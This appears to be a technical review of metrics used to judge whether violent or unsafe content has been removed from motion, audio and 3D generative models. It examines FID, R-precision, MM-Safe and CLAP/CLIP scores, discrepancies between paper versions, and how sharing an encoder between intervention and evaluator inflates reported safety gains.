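The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the two models' FIDs from real violence, 16.358 and 15.659, limit how far apart the models can be. Their roots are 4.04 and 3.96, so the distance between the retrained model and LCR lies between 4.04 − 3.96 = 0.09 (subtracted before rounding) and 4.04 + 3.96 = 8.00. Squaring these gives a direct FID anywhere from about 0.01 to 64. The two sets of outputs could be almost indistinguishable to the encoder, or as much as twice as far from each other, in root FID, as either is from real violence.

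ESD shows this gap in practice. Its forget-set score is only 1.3 points from the reference, the second-best match in the table, but its retain-set FID of 30.679 means that it can no longer produce ordinary motion. It probably fails on violent prompts because it fails on prompts of every kind. De Matteis and colleagues report both scores, so readers can see that ESD did not succeed, but they could not tell from the forget-set score alone.

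The same arithmetic also shows, in LCR's favour, that it clearly changed what the model does with violent prompts. The unedited MoMask scores 1.164, which has a square root of 1.08, so the direct FID between its outputs and LCR's must be at least 8.3. The score can't be used to determine what the model now generates from those prompts.

To settle the matter, one could run the edited and retrained models on the same violent prompts, embed both sets of outputs, and compute the FID between them. A second retrained model with a different random start would show how much difference to expect by chance. This is practical for motion, since De Matteis and colleagues needed only about a day on one graphics processor to train a model on the cleaned data. Their published frames show similar motion from LCR and the retrained model, but for only a few prompts.

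### As far from violence as possible

The opposite reading doesn't need a retrained model. It also makes low scores interpretable, since a model whose outputs still lie very close to real kicks is probably still generating kicks. De Matteis and colleagues draw this conclusion about several edits of BAMM, the other motion model in their benchmark. Fine-tuning and ESD left BAMM's forget-set FID at about 1, where it had started.

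High scores are much harder to interpret. On Motion-X, ESD has a forget-set FID of 200.89, by far the highest in the benchmark. Its retain-set FID is also high, at 172.55, because ESD severely damaged the model as a whole.

Wang and colleagues guard against this by also requiring good retain-set scores. This check works when an edit applies equally to every prompt, but gated SafeMo leaves the model almost unedited for safe prompts. The retain-set score of 0.407 therefore provides very little information about the model that produced the 31.147.

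When Wang and colleagues varied the edit's strength for all prompts together, results on safe prompts worsened steeply above 1.2. The strength used for unsafe prompts is 2.0, so at that setting the edit damages ordinary movement too, and some of the 31.147 probably comes from this general damage. Besides the nearly stationary outputs, Wang and colleagues report feet that slide along the floor. The edited model's outputs on violent prompts are also less varied, with an average distance between randomly paired embeddings of 5.0, compared with 7.3 for unedited DiP.

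In the one-dimensional example, the motionless figure got the highest score. A developer who wants to replace the punch with a wave rather than a frozen figure therefore can't rely on the wave getting a higher FID.

Wang and colleagues do not follow their own rule consistently either. They tested gated SafeMo without the training component that teaches the add-on to reproduce harmful motion accurately. Its FID on the violent prompts used to build the edit rose from 28.1 to 46.9, with no loss on safe prompts, so it was the better model by the stated criterion. But its variety fell to 2.8, and they kept the component for the sake of a "stable trade-off". The decision seems sensible, but it relies on a judgment that forget-set FID does not capture.

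### When the retrained model is itself poor

The first reading assumes that the retrained model is good at everything except violence. On HumanML3D this is roughly true, since its retain-set FID is 0.075 against 0.041 for the unedited model. On Motion-X it isn't:

| MoMask on Motion-X | Forget-set FID | Distance from the reference's score | Retain-set FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 9.942 | – | 11.658 |
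| Unedited | 6.894 | 3.048 | 3.697 |
| LCR | 7.078 | 2.864 | 3.658 |
| RECE | 13.415 | 3.473 | 3.689 |
| Fine-tuned on safe motions | 33.433 | 23.491 | 4.470 |
| UCE | 53.451 | 43.509 | 7.252 |
| ESD | 200.89 | 190.95 | 172.55 |

The retrained model's FID on safe prompts is more than three times that of the unedited model. Training on 15% less data might explain part of this, or the training run may have gone badly. Some of the distance between the retrained model's outputs and real violent motion presumably reflects poor motion in general, and an edit that faithfully copied the model would also reproduce the poor motion.

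LCR's score is the closest to the reference, and the unedited MoMask model comes second, ahead of RECE, UCE, ESD and fine-tuning. LCR's score differs from the unedited model's by only 0.184, less than the uncertainty of about 0.3 that De Matteis and colleagues report for each of the two figures. On this evidence, LCR may have had hardly any effect on Motion-X.

However, that conclusion depends on LCR's forget-set FID on Motion-X, which De Matteis and colleagues give as 7.078 in one part of the paper and 8.331 in another. LCR covers 47% of the gap between the unedited model and the reference if 8.331 is right, but 6% if 7.078 is right.

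BAMM on Motion-X is a more extreme case, with a retain-set FID above 50 in the preprint before any edit. De Matteis and colleagues kept these results out of the main paper. If a model can't produce realistic motion of any kind, we can't tell from its distance to real violence whether an edit worked.

### Scores that changed between versions

The preprint of the LCR paper and the AAAI version report different results for the same methods on the same datasets:

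| MoMask, forget-set FID | Preprint | AAAI version |
|---|---|---|
| HumanML3D, retrained reference | 13.644 | 16.358 |
| HumanML3D, LCR | 12.434 | 15.659 |
| HumanML3D, UCE | 25.039 | 11.860 |
| HumanML3D, RECE | 58.487 | 6.952 |
| Motion-X, unedited | 2.028 | 6.894 |
| Motion-X, retrained reference | 8.435 | 9.942 |
| Motion-X, LCR | 2.218 | 7.078 |

On HumanML3D, LCR is closest to the reference in both versions. But the order of the three methods by score reverses, from RECE, UCE, LCR in the preprint to LCR, UCE, RECE in the AAAI version. Even the unedited model's score on Motion-X more than tripled between versions, so the evaluation must have changed as well as the edits.

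SafeMo takes its comparison figures from the preprint. Wang and colleagues report a forget-set FID on Motion-X 14.4 times that of LCR, which is 32.038 divided by 2.218. With the AAAI figure of 7.078, the ratio is 4.5, and with 8.331 it is 3.8. The ratio claimed for HumanML3D falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Because FID is a squared distance, even the original ratio of 14.4 puts SafeMo's outputs only 3.8 times as far from the real motions as LCR's.

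The Motion-X ratio has a more basic problem, because each team trained its own encoder for that dataset. Their other scores suggest that the encoders' scales differ, which would make a ratio of their FIDs misleading. On safe prompts, the average distance between randomly paired outputs was 19.4 for unedited MoMask in the preprint and 8.5 for gated SafeMo, a difference of about 11. Yet both models had a low FID from real motions, 2.7 for MoMask and 1.2 for SafeMo. If one encoder had produced all these numbers from the same real motions, the Fréchet formula would limit the difference in average distance to about 4.

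Wang and colleagues also give no Motion-X score for DiP before the edit, so it is unclear how much of the 32.038 is due to SafeMo. A fair comparison would run both edited models and both unedited ones on the same prompts and pass their outputs through the same encoder.

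## Retrieval and text-match scores

FID and the kernel distances do not depend on which prompt produced which output. If a motion model swapped its outputs for walking and jumping prompts, its FID might not change. Text-match scores compare each output with its own prompt. The standard ones are R-precision and MM-Dist for motion and the CLAP score for sound. All of them use contrastively trained pairs of encoders.

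### R-precision

To score one generated motion, a tester takes these steps:

1. Put the motion's own prompt together with 31 other prompts from the test set.
2. Embed the motion and all 32 prompts.
3. Rank the prompts by their distance from the motion.
4. Count a hit if the motion's own prompt is the nearest.

R@1 is the share of motions for which the right prompt ranks first. R@3 also counts motions for which it ranks second or third. With 32 candidate prompts, random ranking would give an R@1 of 1/32, or about 0.031, and an R@3 of about 0.094. Some researchers run the test in the other direction. *TACD* (2026), for example, ranks 32 motions by their distance from one prompt, so the chance scores are the same.

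Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because many prompts describe the same movement. Suppose the 32 prompts fall into g groups of interchangeable prompts. In a group of four, each motion has a one-in-four chance of being closest to its own prompt, so the group yields one hit on average. Groups of any other size also average one hit, so the best possible expected R@1 is g/32.

This matters most for the forget set, where similar prompts may explain the unedited MoMask's low score of 0.176 on HumanML3D. If all 32 candidates are violent prompts, a perfect model would get that score when they describe between five and six distinguishable movements. The gap between a perfect model's score and chance may therefore be narrow. *TACD* reduces the problem in one of its tests by also counting a hit when the retrieved motion has a nearly identical caption.

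### MM-Dist and the CLAP score

MM-Dist is the average distance between a prompt's embedding t and the embedding m of the motion generated from it:

MM-Dist = (1/N) Σ ‖tᵢ − mᵢ‖

A lower MM-Dist means a closer match between text and motion. Unlike R@1, MM-Dist has no fixed chance level, and like FID, it can't be compared across encoders. On safe prompts, the unedited MoMask scores 2.9 with the HumanML3D encoder and 8.3 with the Motion-X encoder.

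MM-Dist can also favour bland outputs. Suppose the embeddings of prompts and motions all lie at about the same distance r from a common centre, in many different directions. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so by Pythagoras an unrelated motion is about 1.4r from the prompt. A bland motion whose embedding falls at the centre is only r away. The bland motion therefore gets the better MM-Dist, even though neither motion follows the prompt and a model that always produced either kind would have an R@1 near chance.

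The CLAP score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a text and a sound. Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Human-CLAP*, set negative values to zero:

CLAP score = max(cos(e_audio, e_text), 0)

Other researchers keep the full range from −1 to 1. The CLIP score for images uses the same calculation with a different pair of encoders.

### What a low forget-set score can mean

On the retain set, a good match is always desirable because it suggests the model still does what people ask. On the forget set, researchers treat a poor match as a sign that the violence has gone, but a poor match can have several causes. Given "he dodges and then punches him", an edited model might produce only the dodge, or jumping jacks, or a figure that twitches on the spot. The dodge is the safe alternative a developer would want. It probably gets the highest match score of the three because it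 still fits half of the prompt, so selecting for the lowest score would favor one of the others.

The R@1 results of De Matteis and colleagues for MoMask include an extreme case:

| MoMask, R@1 | HumanML3D, forget | HumanML3D, retain | Motion-X, forget | Motion-X, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.176 | 0.520 | 0.322 | 0.384 |
| Retrained reference | 0.118 | 0.512 | 0.172 | 0.321 |
| LCR | 0.124 | 0.508 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
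| UCE | 0.135 | 0.497 | 0.148 | 0.275 |
| RECE | 0.148 | 0.493 | 0.221 | 0.332 |
| Fine-tuned on safe motions | 0.150 | 0.501 | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| ESD | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.029 | 0.032 |

On Motion-X, ESD scores 0.029 on violent prompts and 0.032 on safe ones. Both scores are at chance, so by this measure the motions are unrelated to the prompts. Judged only by its score on violent prompts, ESD would appear to remove violence more thoroughly than any other method in the table.

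As with FID, De Matteis and colleagues want the edited model's score to match the retrained reference's, not to be as low as possible. That rule doesn't exclude ESD either, even though ESD can no longer follow any prompt. Its forget-set R@1 on Motion-X differs from the reference's by 0.143, about the same as LCR's difference of 0.145. The fine-tuned model is the closest match, only 0.012 away, but its forget-set FID was more than 23 points from the reference's, so which edit best imitates retraining depends on whether R@1 or FID is used.

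LCR closes about 90% of the gap between the unedited model and the reference on HumanML3D, but only 3% on Motion-X. On Motion-X, the score moves from 0.322 to 0.317, and the reference is 0.172. That change is smaller than the stated uncertainty of about 0.01 on each score. This and the FID results make it fairly likely that LCR did almost nothing on Motion-X.

The reference models also show that R@1 can stay above chance after successful forgetting. The retrained MoMask scores 0.118 and 0.172 on the two forget sets, and the retrained DiP, the base model for SafeMo, scores 0.249. These models can presumably still follow the harmless parts of a prompt, such as walking forward before a kick. They may also have learned some kicks that the keyword list missed.

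Wang and colleagues count a lower forget-set R@1 as better. Gated SafeMo scores 0.086, far below its reference's 0.249. But it sometimes produces nearly stationary motions, so some of that difference is probably due to a reduced ability to generate motion rather than the removal of violence.

The SafeMo paper's comparison on safe prompts also needs correcting. The paper reports a retain-set R@1 of 0.386 for gated SafeMo, 34.5% higher than the 0.287 it quotes for LCR on MoMask. But the newer AAAI version of the LCR paper gives 0.508, which puts LCR ahead. That figure is also more plausible, since the same version gives 0.520 for the unedited MoMask, in line with the 0.521 that other researchers report for it on all of HumanML3D.

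SafeMo's edit may have lowered scores on safe prompts by less than the main results suggest. In those results, SafeMo scores 0.386 on safe prompts, well below unedited DiP's 0.482. In a separate test, however, SafeMo scored 0.376 on safe prompts with the edit switched off and 0.378 with the gated edit, so the gap in the main results may come from some difference in set-up.

### MM-Safe

De Matteis and colleagues recognised that random motion would score better on ordinary text-match metrics than motion that correctly avoids the violence. Their solution, MM-Safe, is MM-Dist with the violent words in the prompt masked. "A person gives a kick" becomes "A person gives a ***", and a low score should mean that the motion fits the rest of the prompt. Safe prompts contain nothing to mask, so MM-Safe equals MM-Dist on the retain set.

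| MoMask | HumanML3D, MM-Safe | Motion-X, MM-Safe | Motion-X, MM-Dist on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.593 | 9.291 | 8.267 |
| Retrained reference | 4.497 | 10.426 | 9.025 |
| LCR | 4.770 | 9.364 | 8.329 |
| UCE | 4.626 | 14.470 | 10.843 |
| RECE | 4.899 | 11.205 | 9.142 |
| Fine-tuned on safe motions | 5.002 | 12.838 | 8.992 |
| ESD | 6.397 | 17.977 | 19.001 |

On HumanML3D the score works roughly as intended. The retrained reference does best, and the unedited model does worse than every edit except ESD, which comes last. UCE does slightly better than LCR. With BAMM, LCR improves the score from 4.995 to 4.647, slightly better than the reference's 4.718.

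On Motion-X, the unedited model, MoMask, has the best (lowest) MM-Safe score. De Matteis and colleagues point out that LCR's score is about 16% lower than that of RECE, the next-best method, but MoMask's is 17% lower than RECE's. The retrained reference, which is supposed to be the ideal, scores worse than both LCR and MoMask. Elsewhere the paper gives LCR's score as 9.693 instead of 9.364, which is still between the scores of MoMask and the reference.

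On Motion-X, MM-Safe seems to measure mostly how well a model follows prompts in general. It ranks the seven models in nearly the same order as MM-Dist on safe prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On HumanML3D the correlation is only 0.29. LCR probably does well on Motion-X because it barely changes the model.

Low MM-Safe scores are hard to interpret even when the edit targets a single action. After applying LCR to beating in HumanML3D, De Matteis and colleagues report a score of 4.557 and conclude that the removal worked. For stabbing in Motion-X, they report 7.312 and conclude that stabbing is harder to remove. Each score is lower than LCR's score for violence as a whole on the same dataset, which is nominally better, but the researchers based both conclusions on FID.

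### The meaning of a masked prompt

Part of the problem is that the words around the mask can still describe the violence. One of the unsafe prompts in SafeMo is "the left leg kicks out across the body". With the verb masked, it becomes "the left leg *** out across the body", and a kick is still the obvious way to complete it. A model that generates a kick could easily get a better MM-Safe score than one that generates a waving motion.

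The mask is another source of uncertainty. People wrote the HumanML3D captions to describe movements and had no reason to replace verbs with asterisks, so a text encoder trained on those captions hasn't been trained on masked ones. Depending on how the software splits up text, it may treat "***" as an unknown word, as punctuation, or as nothing. Contrastive training pulls "a person gives a kick" towards kicks, but it doesn't determine where "a person gives a ***" should go. The embedding could stay close to kicks or drift towards some average motion, where the bland outputs described earlier would score well.

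A tester could check this using only real motions, by embedding the masked prompts together with recordings of kicks and waves and seeing which are closer to the prompts. If the kicks are closer, violent motions get a lower, and therefore better, MM-Safe score, even though the metric was supposed to ignore the violence. The tester could also delete the violent word, or replace it with a neutral one such as "moves", then recompute the scores. If the ranking of interventions changed with the choice of mask, it would not be very reliable.

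### Violence that the prompt does not name

When a prompt describes violence without naming it, there is nothing to mask, and MM-Safe again becomes ordinary MM-Dist. A low score now means that the motion closely matches a description of something violent, so De Matteis and colleagues no longer want the score to be low. They want it to be close to the retrained reference's:

| Kind of prompt | Text that the motion is compared with | Desired distance |
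|---|---|---|
| Safe | "A person does jumping jacks" | low |
| Violent, with the word | "A person gives a ***" | low |
| Violent, without the word | "A man swings back and forth his right leg" | close to the reference's |

De Matteis and colleagues say that this reversal assumes the text embedding still captures the violent intent. That is doubtful for the leg-swinging prompt, which also fits a warm-up exercise. If a model generated the warm-up, the motion would be non-violent, but its low distance from the prompt would count against the model.

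The main HumanML3D forget set may have the same problem, because some of its captions probably describe a kick without a violent word. If the test uses those captions, masking leaves them unchanged, and MM-Safe gives the best scores to models that perform the kick. A tester could avoid this by scoring captions that contain a masked word separately from the rest. Motion-X has about one caption per motion, so this can't be why the unedited model scores well there.

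### Agreement with human ratings of motion

Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested these scores most directly in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* They generated motions with four models from prompts in the HumanML3D test set, added the real recordings, and rendered everything as realistic figures in a room. Online workers rated each clip from 0 to 4 for naturalness and for faithfulness to the prompt. After quality checks, 1,400 clips remained, with three ratings each. The raters agreed fairly well on faithfulness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

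Voas and colleagues then calculated how well each automatic score predicted faithfulness, first for individual clips and then for the average of each model:

| Score | Correlation, single clips | Correlation, model averages |
|---|---|---|
| R-precision | 0.036 | 0.816 |
| MM-Dist | 0.025 | −0.212 |
| FID | – | −0.714 |
| MoBERT | 0.488 | 0.991 |

Lower MM-Dist and FID scores are better, so a good result for either would be a strongly negative correlation. MM-Dist was almost useless for single clips and weak for whole models, and Voas and colleagues advise against using it. MM-Safe is the same distance with a word masked, so it probably has the same weakness.

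R-precision did much better on model averages, though its correlation of 0.816 comes from the most favourable setting, which counts a hit if the right match is among the top five. The correlation for single clips was bound to be low because R-precision scores each clip only as a hit or a miss. There are also just five averages to compare, from four models and the real recordings, so the 95% interval around 0.816 runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. The apparent advantage of R-precision over MM-Dist could therefore be luck.

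Voas and colleagues built their own evaluator, MoBERT, which processes the text and the motion together in one network instead of comparing a separate embedding of each. When they also fitted it to some of the human ratings, its correlation with held-out ratings rose to 0.624 for single clips. Single clips matter for safety because a developer needs to know which prompts still produce a punch.

Even the ranking by R-precision can be wrong for stronger models. In *DiMo* (2026), people saw a prompt with a real motion and a generated one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better match. Each comparison used 200 prompts.

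| Motion | R@1 | Choices in favour of the real motion |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | – |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 60% |
| MotionGPT3 | 0.553 | 74% |

R@1 ranks MotionGPT3 first and the real recordings last, but people's preferences were in the reverse order. *DiMo* was promoting its own model, but that doesn't explain why people preferred real recordings to both models. *DiMo* attributes the mismatch to the evaluator, which it says gives higher scores to motions similar to those it was trained on. *MotionGPT3* (2025) also warns that differences between models may have little practical meaning when their scores are near or above the score for real motion. That applies to LCR's small drop on safe HumanML3D prompts, from 0.520 to 0.508, because both scores are close to the score for real recordings.

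*RoleMotion* (2025) notes criticism that the standard evaluator is weak and outdated, and replaces it with newer encoders trained on its own, more detailed captions. Other researchers use AI models to judge rendered clips. *Open-UniMo* (2026) sampled 100 examples for each task and criterion, had people choose between pairs of anonymous outputs, and found strong agreement between the human and AI rankings of the models tested. This supports using the AI judge to compare models, but it doesn't establish how often the judge would miss a punch in a particular clip.

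An evaluator trained on human choices still needs to be checked on each new generator. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) collected 52,563 preference pairs and used them to train an evaluator called MotionCritic. In a test of agreement, all ten annotators gave the same answer on 82% of the questions. But *PP-Motion* (2025) found that MotionCritic's scores matched human choices on 85% of pairs from one motion generator and 68% from another, where guessing would give 50%. MotionCritic's annotators also chose the most natural motion without considering the prompt, so a convincing punch should score well. The evaluator is therefore potentially useful for measuring whether an intervention retains motion quality, but not whether it suppresses harmful motion.

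Even a better text-match score would not resolve the ambiguity on the forget set. The raters in these studies judged ordinary models on how well the motion fitted the prompt or how natural it looked. If asked how well a motion fitted a violent prompt, they would presumably give low marks to both a friendly wave and a frozen figure, and so would an evaluator that imitated them perfectly.

### Agreement with listeners

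Takano and colleagues tested the CLAP score on 2,405 pairs of texts and sounds. The sounds were real recordings and clips from four text-to-audio models. About four listeners rated each pair from 0 (no match) to 10 (exact match). Takano and colleagues included some deliberately mismatched pairs and excluded listeners who rated those too highly.

The rank correlation between the CLAP score and the listeners' ratings was 0.28, and two independently trained versions of CLAP gave almost the same result. The correlation was slightly higher for generated clips (0.34) than for real recordings (0.20), but it varied between generators, from 0.33 for AudioLDM 2 to 0.14 for Tango 2. If an intervention changes the character of a model's sound, it may also change how reliable the CLAP score is, which would complicate comparing scores from before and after the intervention.

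These correlations are for individual clips. Averages over many prompts might match listeners' judgments better, as they seem to with R-precision. But the average could be high even if a few prompts still produce realistic screams.

Takano and colleagues then fine-tuned CLAP on 1,925 rated pairs, far less data than CLAP was originally trained on. The correlation rose to 0.46 overall and 0.58 for generated clips, but reached only 0.31 for Tango 2.

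A suppression test depends mainly on the low end of the scale, where a listener might distinguish a faint scream from no scream. Among generated clips that listeners rated 5 or lower, the correlation between CLAP scores and listener ratings was 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.39 afterwards. A small drop in the CLAP score for one gunfire prompt is therefore very weak evidence that listeners would hear less gunfire. These low correlations don't prove that CLAP is especially bad at judging poor matches, because correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range.

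## When the evaluator shares an encoder with the system it scores

*Shared-encoder circularity* is a fault that occurs whenever the encoder used to score a system's outputs was also used to train the system or to condition, steer or select those outputs. For example, if a developer uses CLIP to steer a model away from gore and then reports lower CLIP scores for gore, much of the improvement follows from the steering itself. The scores may still be right, but they could have improved without any change that a person would notice, so they are weaker evidence than the same scores from an encoder that played no part in producing the outputs.

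### How an evaluator loses its independence

Some generators take their input from the same encoder that the evaluator uses. AudioLDM is trained to reconstruct a sound from its CLAP embedding. At generation time it is given the CLAP embedding of the prompt instead, which works because CLAP places matching texts and sounds close together. A CLAP score for AudioLDM therefore mostly measures how closely the output's embedding matches the one the model was given. If CLAP wrongly placed the word "scream" among recordings of cheering crowds, AudioLDM would produce cheering and still get a high score.

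An intervention on such a model can succeed by arithmetic alone. Let e be the embedding of a prompt and u the embedding of "scream", both of length 1. A developer removes the part of e that points along u:

e′ = e − (e·u)u

The similarity between e′ and u is then (e·u) − (e·u)(u·u) = 0. If the generator reproduces e′ faithfully, its output has a CLAP score of 0 for "scream", even if a listener hears a scream.

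In the listener ratings that Takano and colleagues analysed, CLAP scores had a correlation with the ratings of 0.29 for AudioLDM and 0.33 for AudioLDM 2, which both use CLAP embeddings. The correlation was only 0.18 for Tango, which uses a language model's encoder for prompts. These figures don't show that sharing an encoder is harmless, because a correlation within one model shows only how well CLAP ranks that model's clips. If sharing the encoder raised every AudioLDM score by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change, but a comparison between AudioLDM and Tango would be unfair.

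The same problem arises with other kinds of generator. TRELLIS, a 3D generator, encodes its prompts with CLIP. Dziekan and colleagues also use CLIP as one of several evaluators, and they use those evaluators to choose the test prompts and seeds. In voice removal, the problem arises with the encoder that recognises speakers.

The evaluator's encoder can also be part of the intervention's training loss. SafeMo trains its add-on partly with a contrastive loss that pulls each violent motion towards its caption. Subtracting the add-on should push the two apart, and R@1 depends on how close they are. Wang and colleagues don't name the encoders used in this loss, so they may or may not be the ones used to compute R@1.

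SafeMo's ablation suggests that the loss isn't the main reason for its low scores. Removing the whole training component that contains the loss lowered the gated version's R@1 on the prompts used to build the edit even further, from 0.095 to 0.054. It raised the fixed-strength version's R@1 from 0.202 to 0.219, compared with 0.252 for no edit, so about a third of that version's drop depended on the component. The component also includes several losses on the movement itself, which may account for some of that third.

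LCR avoids both problems. MoMask encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, LCR selects codes from MoMask's codebook, and a separate pair of encoders produces the scores. However, on HumanML3D those encoders were trained on the same captions as MoMask. If the captions describe every raised fist as a punch, the generator and the evaluator may both learn the mistake.

The motion scores are also not independent of one another, because they use the same motion encoder. In the preprint by De Matteis and colleagues, replacing 32 codes instead of four raised the forget-set FID and lowered R@1 from 0.142 to 0.129. Both changes suggest more forgetting, but both could also occur if the encoder represents the edited motions poorly.

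### How selection inflates a score

Suppose that an encoder's harm score S is the harm H that a person would see plus an error E specific to the encoder:

S = H + E

Assume E is unrelated to H, both are roughly bell-shaped, and S and H have a correlation of 0.5. If H has a standard deviation of 1, S must have a standard deviation of 2. The variance of S is therefore 4, of which 1 comes from harm and 3 from error.

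Now someone selects outputs whose scores are two standard deviations below average, which is 4 points lower. On average, the drop divides in proportion to the variances:

- fall in H = 4 × 1/4 = 1
- fall in E = 4 × 3/4 = 3

If the correlation between score and harm is ρ, selecting outputs whose scores are k standard deviations lower reduces harm by ρk standard deviations. When ρ is 0.5, lowering the score by two standard deviations therefore reduces harm by only one. With the correlation of 0.28 that Takano and colleagues found for CLAP, the same selection would change what listeners hear by about 0.56 standard deviations.

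Selection can be much stronger than this. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) shows pictures from DALL-E, an earlier image model, that CLIP had ranked best out of 256 attempts. The best of 256 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If CLIP's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings, the ratings would improve by 1.4 standard deviations.

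A tester can correct for selection if people have rated ordinary outputs for harm across the whole range of scores. Choosing outputs by their score doesn't change how harmful outputs with that score tend to be, so the tester can use the ratings to look up how much harm to expect at the selected score.

### Why direct optimisation can do worse

Selection is limited to outputs the model would have produced anyway, but an optimiser can also alter an output, or the model itself, in whatever way lowers the score fastest. Removing blood from a face may require many coordinated changes, while adding a faint texture might move the embedding just as far. In the worst case, the whole 4-point drop comes from E and the harm stays the same. The ratings of ordinary outputs no longer help, because the optimised outputs are unlike the ones people rated.

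Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. They represented each object as a small neural network that gives the density and colour of every point in space, then adjusted the network until its rendered views had a high CLIP similarity to a caption. Without further constraints, the result contained half-transparent fragments floating in front of the camera, which satisfied the CLIP objective but didn't look right to people. Jain and colleagues had to add rules that kept most of the space empty and the object inside a box.

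Nichol and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two ways of steering an image model towards its prompt. CLIP guidance adjusts each denoising step to raise CLIP similarity. Classifier-free guidance uses only the image model and amplifies the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. CLIP guidance gave higher CLIP scores, but people preferred the images from classifier-free guidance for realism and fit to the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that the scoring model wrongly rates as good matches.

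### The move to held-out encoders

Image researchers dealt with this problem before anyone applied it to safety. They used to compute R-precision with a pair of encoders called DAMSM, ranking an image's own caption against 99 others. In *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most image generators had also trained with DAMSM, which gave them an advantage over generators that hadn't. They switched to CLIP for scoring and tested three generators. These are the results for one set of flower captions:

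| Generator | Trained with DAMSM? | R-precision with DAMSM | R-precision with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | yes | 61.2% | 49.1% |
| ControlGAN | yes | 56.1% | 33.2% |
| DF-GAN | no | 41.5% | 43.5% |

ControlGAN was 15 points ahead of DF-GAN when scored with DAMSM, but 10 points behind when scored with CLIP. On bird captions, ControlGAN stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 24 points with DAMSM to 10 with CLIP.

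CLIP was not fully independent in this study, because Park and colleagues fine-tuned it on the entire bird and flower datasets, which include the generators' training data. It was also not very accurate. When people chose the better of two captions for a DM-GAN image, CLIP's choice matched theirs 65% of the time in one of four tests, but only 52% to 56% in the others. DAMSM's choice matched 48% to 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Replacing the shared encoder made the comparison between generators fairer, but the new score was still a poor guide to whether a particular image was correct.

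Jain and colleagues also scored their objects with a different encoder from the one that had shaped them, and from a camera height that the optimisation had not used. They published the same-encoder scores as well, so readers can see how large the effect is. CLIP B/32 and CLIP B/16 are two sizes of CLIP trained on the same 400 million captioned images. LiT is a similar pair of encoders trained on a different set of 3.6 billion. The figures give the percentage of images whose own caption ranked first:

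| Images scored | By CLIP B/32 | By CLIP B/16 | By LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Objects optimised with CLIP B/32 | 86.6 (same encoder) | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| Objects optimised with CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 (same encoder) | 35.6 |
| Objects optimised with LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 (same encoder) |

Generated objects scored higher than real photographs when evaluated with the encoder used to make them, and lower than real photographs when evaluated with any other encoder. Objects made with CLIP B/16 matched their captions 94% of the time when evaluated with CLIP B/16, but 36% when evaluated with LiT.

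All three encoders did about equally well on real photographs, so a developer who had validated them only on photographs would have had no warning that they would disagree so badly about optimised objects. The same could happen if a developer validates an audio encoder on real screams and then uses it to score a model trained to avoid screams.

*Alpha-CLIP* (2023), which presents a version of CLIP that can focus on a chosen part of an image, also used separate encoders for optimisation and scoring. It reused the 153 captions from Dream Fields, optimised the objects with Alpha-CLIP B/16 and scored them with the original CLIP B/32. These two encoders are closely related, so they may share more errors than CLIP and LiT do.

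### CLIP as both penalty and judge in 3DEditSafe

3DEditSafe, from May 2026, uses CLIP both to intervene and to measure success. It protects EditSplat, a program that changes an existing 3D scene according to a text instruction. EditSplat renders the scene from many viewpoints, edits each picture with an image model, and then adjusts the scene's Gaussians until the rendered views match the edited pictures. If a user asks for a bloodied face, the blood becomes part of the scene and can appear from every side.

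3DEditSafe adds a penalty to this last step. For a rendered view I and a list of unsafe concepts c₁, c₂ and so on, such as gore, the penalty is

L = max(0, maxⱼ cos(I, cⱼ) − 0.16)

where cos is the similarity between CLIP embeddings. The optimiser is therefore under pressure to change any view whose similarity to the nearest unsafe concept exceeds 0.16. Another term pulls the views towards the prompt's CLIP embedding with the unsafe part subtracted, as in the "scream" example. A separate step blends strongly red or saturated pixels in the edited pictures back towards the original. These measures apply only to prompts that an initial risk check flags.

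*3DEditSafe* measures success by the CLIP similarity between views and unsafe concepts, and by the share of views whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. A scene counts as unsafe if any view exceeds that threshold. The penalty therefore acts directly on the reported quantity. The paper doesn't state the threshold or the CLIP version, so it is unclear whether the penalty and the score use the same version.

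The test covers 20 unsafe prompts on six objects: a bear, a dinosaur, a stone horse, a face and two people. The figures below are averages over the six objects. The middle column is for a simpler defence that guides only the image model and has no CLIP penalty on the 3D scene.

| Measure | No protection | Image guidance only | 3DEditSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to unsafe concepts | 0.270 | 0.269 | 0.237 |
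| Unsafe views | 34.7% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Unsafe scenes | 72.2% | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| CLIP similarity to the prompt | 0.266 | 0.265 | 0.233 |
| Artifact score (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.130 |

Of the 20 scenes, 13 were unsafe without protection and seven were unsafe with it. If no scene changed from safe to unsafe, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The drop in the score is therefore probably real, but it's less clear how much of it reflects less harm.

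The scores for harm and for following the prompt are nearly identical, which is one reason for doubt. They agree to three decimal places under all three methods for the bear and one of the people, and they differ by at most 0.003 for the dinosaur, the horse and the other person. The harm score is never lower than the prompt score. This is probably because the list of unsafe concepts used for scoring includes the prompt itself, which is usually the closest match.

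If so, a lower unsafe score means only that the scene fits the prompt less well. The blood could be gone, the edit could have failed, or the bear could have degraded into noise. *3DEditSafe* says that lower prompt similarity is expected because the prompts are unsafe, and that readers should interpret it alongside the other results. But the main safety results come from almost the same number, so they do little to help readers interpret it.

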